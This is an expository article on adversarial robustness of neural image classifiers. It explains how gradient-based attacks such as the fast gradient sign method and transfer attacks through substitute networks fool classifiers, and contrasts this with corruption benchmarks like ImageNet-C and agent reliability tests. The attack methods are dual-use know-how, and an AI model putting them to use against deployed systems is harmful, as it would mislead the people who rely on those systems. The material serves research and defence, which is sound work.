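# Adversarial robustness of neural networks, and why it is a stricter standard than accuracy under natural perturbation

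## Neural network classifiers and the discovery of adversarial examples

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give the right answer even when someone has altered the input, within a stated limit, to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into categories such as "panda" or "ostrich". Good classifiers label nearly all ordinary pictures correctly, and many of them cope with noise, blur or bad weather. Yet a change too slight for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a picture if someone designs the change for that network. An input altered on purpose so that the network gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. A network can therefore have high accuracy under natural perturbation, which is an average over changes that happen to occur, and still have very poor adversarial robustness, which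 requires the right answer under every change in a stated set.

### How a classifier arrives at a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a vector x of 784 numbers. The classifier is a function that takes x and returns a score for each class, and it labels the image with the highest-scoring class. A function called softmax usually then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). People read these numbers as probabilities and call the one for the chosen label the network's confidence, though nothing guarantees that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

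The network computes scores from the pixels in several layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, so as long as no unit switches between zero and positive, a small change to the pixels changes the scores exactly as it would in a linear model.

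Suppose a picture shows a cat and the network's scores are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 2 − 1 = 1. The network labels the picture correctly when the margin is positive, so an attacker has to push it below zero to cause an error. Softmax turns the three scores into confidences of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

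Training uses a loss, which measures how bad an answer is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. For the cat it is about 0.41, and it would be 4.6 if the network gave "cat" a probability of only 1%. A training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

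Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel value increased. Ordinary training doesn't use this gradient, but an attacker does. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, explains that training holds the data fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attack holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

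After training, developers run the network on test images it has never processed and measure the share it labels correctly. This share is called clean accuracy when the images are unaltered. It predicts performance in use assuming that future inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the training and test data. An attacker can violate this assumption by searching for a single input that causes an error and sending it repeatedly.

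Three image collections recur throughout this research:

- MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, of which 10,000 are for testing.
- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, again with 10,000 for testing.
- ImageNet is far larger. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the annual contest built on it, with millions of photographs, and the classification task that robustness researchers take from it has 1,000 classes.

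### Measuring the size of a change

The distance between an altered image and the original can be measured by a norm of the perturbation. Suppose an image has four pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), and the perturbation is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, 0.03). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, which is 0.03. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is √(4 × 0.0009) = 0.06. If only the first pixel changes, by 0.06, the ℓ2 norm is still 0.06, but the ℓ∞ norm doubles. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker can change every pixel by the full amount. An ℓ2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so an attacker can make small changes to many pixels or a larger change to one.

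The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. A common radius for colour images is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Ordinary image files store each pixel value as a level from 0 to 255, so this radius lets every value move up or down by at most eight levels, or about 3% of the range. The total change can still be considerable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by eight levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge, but both are easy to compute and to state precisely.

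### From spam filters to ostriches

People were deceiving classifiers well before anyone tried it on deep networks. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter and leave the message readable. Spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate email. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to evade detectors of malicious PDF files, including small neural networks.

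At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, most of them at Google and New York University, reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* their discovery that the newest and most accurate image networks fail on changes that people can hardly see. The paper started from an expectation, shared by most of the field, that a network that generalises well should give the same label before and after a tiny change to a photograph, because such a change cannot alter what the photograph shows.

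For an image x and a chosen wrong label, Szegedy et al. looked for the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 norm such that the network gave x + r the wrong label and every pixel of x + r stayed between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is too hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss computed with the wrong label as the target. They did this with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based method, and adjusted the weight to find a small perturbation that produced the wrong label.

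The search succeeded on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. For AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, they printed ordinary photographs next to altered copies that look the same, and AlexNet labelled every copy "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two grey levels per pixel. On MNIST the changes had to be larger, around 0.06, or about 15 grey levels. A small network that misread 1.64% of ordinary test digits misread every altered digit at an average distortion of 0.058.

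In the same experiments, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to the digits for comparison. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, many times larger than the adversarial changes, and a person could hardly read the resulting images. Accuracy on them was still 51%.

They also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network often fools another. To test how widely this holds, they split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained three networks. Networks A and B had different layer sizes and learned from the same half. Network C had the same layer sizes as A and learned from the other half. They then altered test images until A got all of them wrong, and gave those images to B and C.

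| Test images | Errors by B (same data, different layers) | Errors by C (different data, same layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered to fool A, size 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Altered to fool A, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |

The smallest changes that fool A transfer only weakly to C, where they cause 5.9% errors, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. When the same changes are made somewhat larger, at 0.1, they cause 43% errors in C, even though it shares no training images with A. Random noise of that size has almost no effect. This transfer makes it unlikely that adversarial examples are accidents of one training run. It also matters for security, because an attacker without access to a network can train a substitute, find adversarial examples for it, and use them against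 the real target.

### The fast gradient sign method

The search of 2013 was slow, because it solved an optimisation problem many times over for each image. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step, the fast gradient sign method. Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x whose correct label is y. The method then runs as follows:

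1. Run the network on x and compute the loss J(θ, x, y).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, which holds one number per pixel value.
3. Discard the sizes of these numbers and keep their signs, +1 where brightening the pixel would raise the loss and −1 where darkening it would.
4. Move every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign.

In one line, the altered image is

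x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The method keeps only the signs of the gradient because the perturbation is limited in the ℓ∞ norm. Near x the loss is almost linear, so a perturbation η raises it by about g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + …, where the gᵢ are the entries of the gradient. Each ηᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, independently of the others. Each term is therefore largest when its pixel changes by the full ε in the direction of gᵢ, however small gᵢ is, and the total increase is about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …). For example, if the gradient at the four-pixel image above is (0.5, −1.0, 0.2, 0.8) and ε is 0.03, the perturbation is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, 0.03) and the loss rises by about 0.03 × 2.5 = 0.075. This increase is small, but a photograph has many thousands of pixel values, and each adds a small amount to the total.

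For a linear classifier, the step is the worst possible change within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell threes from sevens. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the step only approximates this worst case, and attacks that take many smaller steps cause more errors.

The best-known illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after one step of the method, "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The step size was ε = 0.007, which in GoogLeNet's internal scale corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, so no pixel value changed by more than about one level out of 256. The added pattern alone looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode"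 with 8.2% confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues also ran the method on whole test sets to measure how often it works. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The same kind of network misclassified 0.94% of unaltered digits. On CIFAR-10 images that had already been rescaled in preprocessing, the error rate was 87.15% with ε = 0.1. Unlike the changes to the panda, which seem invisible, the MNIST changes are plainly visible, since 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. The justification for such a large ε is that each MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

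The method needs so little computation that researchers could generate adversarial examples in bulk, even during training, and this considerably influenced later work. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) connects the wide use of the ℓ∞ norm in robustness proofs with the ε of this attack.

### The puzzle

Szegedy and colleagues ended their paper by asking how a network that generalises well to new images can be confused by images indistinguishable from them. They guessed that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as rational numbers lie close to every point on a line. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur. Goodfellow and colleagues likened the classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well only on naturally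 occurring data. Theoretical work on the question continued with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which examines pairs of inputs that look identical to a person but get different outputs.

The training objective explains part of the apparent contradiction. Mądry and colleagues point out that training lowers the average loss over one data distribution without accounting for an adversary, so a high test score does not guarantee correct classification of inputs chosen to cause errors. This does not explain why the errors lie so close to ordinary images, or why a single gradient is enough to find them. The maxout network classified more than 99% of the MNIST test digits correctly, but for about nine in ten of them, a single gradient step produced a version that the network misclassified and a person would still read as the same digit.

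## Accuracy under natural perturbation

When Szegedy and colleagues tested digit networks on random noise, they were measuring accuracy under natural perturbation. Its definition needs two probability distributions. The first, D, produces an input x together with its correct label y. The second, C, produces a perturbation c, a function that turns x into an altered input c(x). For a classifier f,

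accuracy under natural perturbation = E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ].

To measure accuracy under natural perturbation, one draws many inputs, applies a randomly drawn perturbation to each, and computes the share that the classifier labels correctly. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) defined this as corruption robustness in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* and contrasted it with adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change for a given classifier.

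Accuracy under natural perturbation depends on how often each perturbation occurs, as well as on the network. Suppose a network labels 95% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones correctly. If one image in ten is foggy, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If half the images are foggy, its accuracy is 77.5%. The reported accuracy therefore means little unless the tester also states the distribution of perturbations.

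Random sampling is enough to estimate this accuracy. With n independent draws and a true accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.3 percentage points for p = 90% and n = 10,000. The formula is the same regardless of the number of pixels or possible perturbations.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a measure of stability, which compares the network's answer on the altered input with its answer f(x) on the unaltered input, instead of with the correct label y. They estimated it on sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. When the image was gradually rescaled, ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. A network can be stable but inaccurate if it keeps giving the same wrong label.

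### Corruptions, distribution shift and paraphrase

Researchers use "natural robustness" for at least three things:

- **Common corruptions** degrade an existing input, for example through noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression. A program can simulate them, so they fit the definition above directly.
- **Natural distribution shift** is a change in where the inputs come from, such as a new camera, place or year. No function turns the old photographs into the new ones. The tester has to collect and label inputs from a new distribution D′ and measure the share of correct answers there.
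- **Meaning-preserving changes** alter the wording or format of an input but leave the task the same. Paraphrases are the main example. Here c is the rewriting, and someone has to check that it really preserves the meaning.

Terminology varies between papers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reserves "natural" for unmodified images and calls simulated corruptions "synthetic". *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) makes the same division, separating corrupted CIFAR-10 images from a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set. Both kinds of change count as natural perturbations here, because nobody chooses them to make a particular network fail.

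### How ImageNet-C works

The standard benchmark for common corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the ImageNet validation images. They wrote programs for 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

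Each of the 15 types of corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corruptions in all. Where possible, the programs add random variation, so that every image gets its own fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test would then overstate how well a network handles new ones. Earlier experiments had found that fine-tuning a network on one kind of blur was not enough for it to handle other kinds.

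The score combines the 75 error rates in three steps:

1. Measure the network's error rate E_{s,c} for each corruption type c at each severity s.
2. For each type, add the five error rates and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. The result is the corruption error, CE_c = (Σₛ E_{s,c}) / (Σₛ E_{s,c} of AlexNet).
3. Average the 15 corruption errors to get the mean corruption error, or mCE.

A network's error on each type of corruption is divided by AlexNet's error on the same type, because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet therefore scores 100%, and lower scores are better. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any network could serve as the baseline.

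Take ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images on average over the five severities, and ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80%. Its actual error rate is therefore about 0.80 × 88.6% = 71%, compared with 23.9% on clean images. The same calculation works for the other types:

| Corruption | AlexNet's error rate | Corruption error of ResNet-50 | ResNet-50's error rate |
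|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | 71% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | 54% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77% | 47% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 32% |

ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, which is easy to misread as an error rate. Its average error rate over all 15 corruption types is about 61%.

A better mCE can also come from better accuracy on clean images. AlexNet's error rate rises from 43.5% on clean images to about 79% on corrupted ones, an increase of 35 points, while ResNet-50's rises by 37 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured this increase with a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105% on it, and they concluded that corruption robustness had barely changed between the two networks. Some larger designs did make progress. ResNeXt-101, for example, reached an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

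The mCE is an average over a distribution that its designers chose. It counts all 15 corruption types equally, however common each is in practice. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much an error under each type counts. One extra percentage point of error raises the corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness, but by only 1.1 for impulse noise, where AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images. An operator who knows the conditions of use would do better to reweight the separate error rates, which can differ a great deal. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, averages 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, but this ranges from 13.0% under Gaussian noise to 55.0% under changed brightness.

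*SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the corruption often obscures the object the network is supposed to recognise. Some errors at that level may therefore not reflect a weakness in the network.

### Whether gains on corruptions carry over to new photographs

In 2020 Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions to see whether progress on simulated corruptions implies progress on newly collected photographs, which are harder to obtain. Their main natural shift was ImageNetV2, a test set that Recht and colleagues had collected to reproduce the original one. People score about equally well on both sets, but every standard network did worse on ImageNetV2.

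Taori and colleagues first had to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Imagine one network that falls from 80% on the original test set to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the shifted set, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To compare such networks, they took 78 networks trained without any special robustness method and fitted a curve β that predicts shifted accuracy from original accuracy. On ImageNetV2 the fit was almost perfect. The effective robustness of a network f is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

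ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. If networks with 80% original accuracy typically score 70% on the shifted set, a network that scores 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Many networks had high effective robustness on corrupted images but almost none on ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two measures was 0.24, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average over all corruptions did. But training on those corruptions did not produce substantial effective robustness on new datasets.

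The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, this reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network, trained on 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Results also depended on the shift. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, combining two methods that train on artificially altered images increased effective robustness by 11.2 points.

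Later evidence, from a different task, is more favourable to simulated corruptions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) studied semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a scene. It compared performance under simulated corruptions with performance on photographs taken in real bad weather and found a strong correlation between the averages. This is compatible with the result from Taori and colleagues, because simulated fog resembles real fog more closely than it resembles a change of photographers. A correlation between raw scores also partly reflects that some networks are better at everything, an effect that Taori and colleagues had removed.

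### Corruption benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

ImageNet-C was meant to test networks on corruptions absent from their training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that it no longer does so for networks trained on web images. They easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression in LAION, a very large web collection. A high score may therefore show that the network has trained on similar images rather than that it can handle unfamiliar ones. This hardly matters for predicting performance in ordinary use, since a network that learned to handle fog from foggy photographs is still useful in fog.

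To restore the original test, Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with image patches like stickers. The researchers compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who classified distorted images in 11,400 laboratory trials. The best models matched the best person on three distortions and clearly beat the best person on the other three. Fine-tuning on the distortions raised one large network's accuracy from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics. Once developers train on such a benchmark, it no longer tests how models handle unfamiliar changes.

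Scores on ImageNet-C keep improving. The network in *DINOv3* (2025), which learned from images without human labels, scores 19.6, where lower is better, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2. Smaller networks still lose a lot of accuracy on corrupted images. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, the medium-sized pretrained network ViT-B is 86.8% accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, about a tenth below its clean accuracy. On a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy falls from about 81% to 51.8%.

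Researchers still use ImageNet-C but now test on other datasets too. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports results on ImageNet-C and two newer sets, one with ten further corruptions and one with twelve that take account of the three-dimensional scene. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) pairs ImageNet-C with sketches and artistic renditions, on the grounds that low-level corruptions and changes of style or source test different aspects of robustness. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of ordinary image edits, including JPEG compression and adjustments to brightness and contrast, and found that the models were generally not robust.

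Most of these benchmarks apply one change at a time, while a real photograph can be dark, blurred and from an unfamiliar place at once. In about 100,000 experiments, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that simultaneous shifts are harder for models than single ones. An average over single changes can therefore overstate accuracy in ordinary use.

### Agents under paraphrases and faults

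The same standard applies to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as web browsers and databases. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier work had verified as free of errors.

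Their robustness score is the accuracy under perturbation divided by the baseline accuracy, capped at 1:

R = min(Acc_perturbed / Acc_baseline, 1).

The score is an agent's completion rate under perturbation divided by its normal completion rate. An agent that completes 60% of tasks normally and 45% under perturbation scores 0.75. Dividing separates robustness from capability, so an agent that completes 20% of tasks in both conditions scores a perfect 1. An agent also scores 1 if the perturbation makes it fail ten tasks it normally completes and complete ten it normally fails, because the score depends only on the totals.

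Rabanser and colleagues measured this score for three kinds of perturbation:

- **Paraphrases.** GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways that imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- **Environment changes.** The tools returned the same information in another format, for example with renamed fields or "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00".
- **Faults.** Each tool call had a probability of 0.2 of triggering a fault, most often a timeout or a server error.

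Most models scored near the ceiling under faults and environment changes. Their scores differed more under paraphrasing, and several models dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading has less effect on τ-bench because it allows only a narrow set of valid actions, while on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead to an entirely different search.

The near-perfect fault scores partly reflect how mild the faults were. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A fault therefore reaches the agent on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would meet at least one fault in about 35% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the environment also cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use, and they exclude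 adversarial attacks from their scope. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can handle careless typing and unreliable servers, but not that it can handle a web page written to mislead it.

### Expected failures and rare failures

Accuracy under natural perturbation is the right figure for planning ordinary use. If a network reads 97% of parcel labels correctly under the lighting and dirt of a particular depot, and the depot handles 100,000 parcels a day, the staff should expect about 3,000 misread labels daily and can decide how many people they need to correct them.

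Accuracy under natural perturbation is much less informative about rare failures than about common ones. Suppose a network fails on one perturbation in a million. A test with 10,000 random draws has only about a 1% chance of finding such a failure. If the test finds none, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate. A failure this rare hardly matters when perturbations arise by chance, but it matters when an attacker can search for it.

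Networks with the same average accuracy can also distribute their failures differently over inputs. For example, of two networks with 90% accuracy, one might fail on a tenth of the perturbations of every image, while the other fails on every perturbation of a tenth of the images and never on the rest. They make equally many errors in ordinary use, but someone who can choose the perturbation can make the first network fail on every image and the second on only one image in ten.

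## Adversarial robustness and the sense in which it is stricter

An attacker who can choose the perturbation needs only one that causes an error. Robust accuracy therefore replaces the average over perturbations with a minimum over the perturbation set S, which contains every change the attacker is allowed to make:

robust accuracy = E_{(x,y)∼D} [ min_{c∈S} 1( f(c(x)) = y ) ].

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the classifier labels the altered input correctly and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only when the label is correct for every c in S, so a single harmful change makes the input count as a failure. The measure still averages over inputs. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), defines robust accuracy in the same way.

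The margin gives an equivalent test. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states it for a norm ball, requiring every wrong class to score below the correct class at every point of the ball. With a margin of 1, the cat picture counts as robust if the worst change in the ball lowers the margin by 0.9, but fails if that change lowers it by 1.1, however harmless the other changes are.

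Some researchers instead measure the size of the smallest change that causes an error on each input, and report the average or median of these distances. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of inputs whose distance is larger than ε. The average distance carries less information. For example, two inputs with distances of 0.02 and 0.04 have the same average as two with distances of 0.001 and 0.059, but at ε = 0.01 robust accuracy is 100% for the first pair and 50% for the second.

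Robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall as the set S grows, and with a large enough set no classifier can do well. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, a grey image with every pixel value at 0.5 lies in the ball around every picture. A classifier gives that grey image a single label, so it fails on all pictures of the other classes. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, therefore cannot exceed 10% at this radius. Researchers try to choose S so that the correct label stays the same throughout. Croce and colleagues use a radius of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet.

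### What a threat model specifies

A robust accuracy figure means little without a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's capabilities, goals and knowledge. The paper argues that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker without limits could replace the whole picture. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, also sorts attacks by the same three criteria.

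For images, the threat model usually limits the attacker's changes to a norm ball around the original image. In other fields, a size limit can be irrelevant. Someone who writes a malicious program can rewrite as much of it as they like, as long as it still does its damage. The threat model should also state whether the attacker controls the classifier's input directly. Research on images usually assumes that the attacker can set each pixel value, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls the pixels only through a camera.

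An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) notes that untargeted adversarial examples are easier to find and harder to defend against. With ten classes, an untargeted attacker can succeed in nine ways and a targeted attacker in only one, so a network's accuracy against the best targeted attack is at least as high as its robust accuracy. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. The operator of a malware detector may worry much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs made to look malicious.

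A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but may be able to send inputs and observe the labels or confidences. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. This matches Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a key is public. A defender may keep some information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and if an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can meet these conditions, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

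Robust accuracy does not depend on what the attacker knows. A harmful change in S counts against the network even if nobody knows how to find it. The attacker's knowledge does affect measurements of robust accuracy, because a poorly informed attacker misses errors that a well-informed one would find. A network that withstands every white-box attacker therefore also withstands every black-box attacker with the same allowed changes, but the converse does not hold.

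The threat model also limits what counts as refuting a defence. Suppose developers claim robustness to changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, and a critic fools their network by changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, which gives an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5. Carlini and colleagues would call this result useful, because it shows that the defence may be of limited practical value, but they would not call the defence broken.

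### The same label or the correct label

Meng and colleagues, whose 2022 survey classifies methods for proving robustness, give a formal definition that does not mention the correct label. Let x_a be the original input and x_b an altered one, and let y_a and y_b be the labels that the network gives them. The network is robust within the distance Δ if

‖x_a − x_b‖_p ≤ Δ → y_a = y_b.

The definition requires a network to give the same output for all inputs within the set distance, but that output may be wrong. A network that labels a cat image and everything within that distance of it "dog" satisfies the definition. So does a network that labels every image "cat", whatever distance is set, although it classifies only 10% of CIFAR-10 correctly.

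Robust accuracy also requires the label to be correct. If S includes leaving the input unchanged, an input counts towards robust accuracy when the network labels the original correctly and keeps that label throughout S. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. For 70 of the 100, it gives the same label throughout the ball, but that label is wrong for 5 of the 70. The network is robust in Meng and colleagues' sense on 70% of the images, and its robust accuracy is 65%.

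Usage is not consistent, even within a single paper. In an introductory example, Meng and colleagues compare the altered input's label with the one in the training data, which is the stronger requirement. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, prefer the comparison with the network's own output because their training method uses separate weighted terms for accuracy and robustness. If the robustness term compared against the true label, it would also penalise a network for being stable but wrong, and the weights would no longer control the balance between the two aims. Stability is also the only property one can check on a new input in use, when nobody yet knows the correct label. However, the correct label is the better comparison for reporting how well a classifier performs under attack, because it counts stable but wrong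 outputs as errors.

No useful classifier can satisfy Meng and colleagues' definition at every possible input. If we change a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in tiny steps, a network that labels both pictures correctly must change its label at some step. The pictures just before and after that step are almost identical but have different labels. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, credit this argument to Leino and colleagues. Researchers therefore usually ask for robustness only around particular inputs, such as the images of a test set. Leino and colleagues instead let the classifier decline to answer. If it declines throughout a wide enough strip between any two classes, no two inputs within the set distance of each other receive conflicting labels.

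### Why the worst case cannot beat the average

Let f be a classifier, S a set of perturbations and C any distribution over S. For an input x with correct label y and a perturbation c in S, let a(c) be 1 if f labels c(x) correctly and 0 otherwise.

1. For every c in S, min_{c′∈S} a(c′) ≤ a(c), because a minimum is never larger than any of the values it is taken over.
2. Averaging over c drawn from C gives min_{c′∈S} a(c′) ≤ E_{c∼C}[a(c)], since the left side does not depend on c.
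3. Averaging over inputs gives robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under C.

If S contains "no change", choosing it as c in step 1 shows in the same way that robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

The proof holds for any network and any C that stays within S. A robust accuracy of 70% therefore guarantees at least 70% accuracy under every distribution over S, so an operator can rely on it without knowing how often each perturbation occurs.

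A network can have nearly 100% accuracy under random changes and 0% robust accuracy. Suppose a test set has ten inputs and S contains 100 changes, one of which is "no change". Network A labels every unaltered input correctly, but for each input exactly one of the other 99 changes causes an error. It is correct on 990 of the 1,000 combinations of input and change, so its accuracy under a uniformly random change is 99%. Its robust accuracy is 0% because every input has a change that causes an error. Network B labels one input wrongly under all 100 changes and makes no other errors, so both its accuracies are 90%.

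| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a random change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Network B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Network A is better in ordinary use and useless against an attacker who can try all 100 changes.

In such a small set, even random search would soon find network A's errors. If a tester draws ten changes independently for each input and counts the input as correct only when the network gets all ten right, the expected score is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With 100 draws it is 37%, and with 500 it is below 1%. Realistic sets are far too large to search this way. In a ball of eight grey levels around a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, giving about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different images. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly over a norm ball is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so probably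 no method is both exact and fast on every network.

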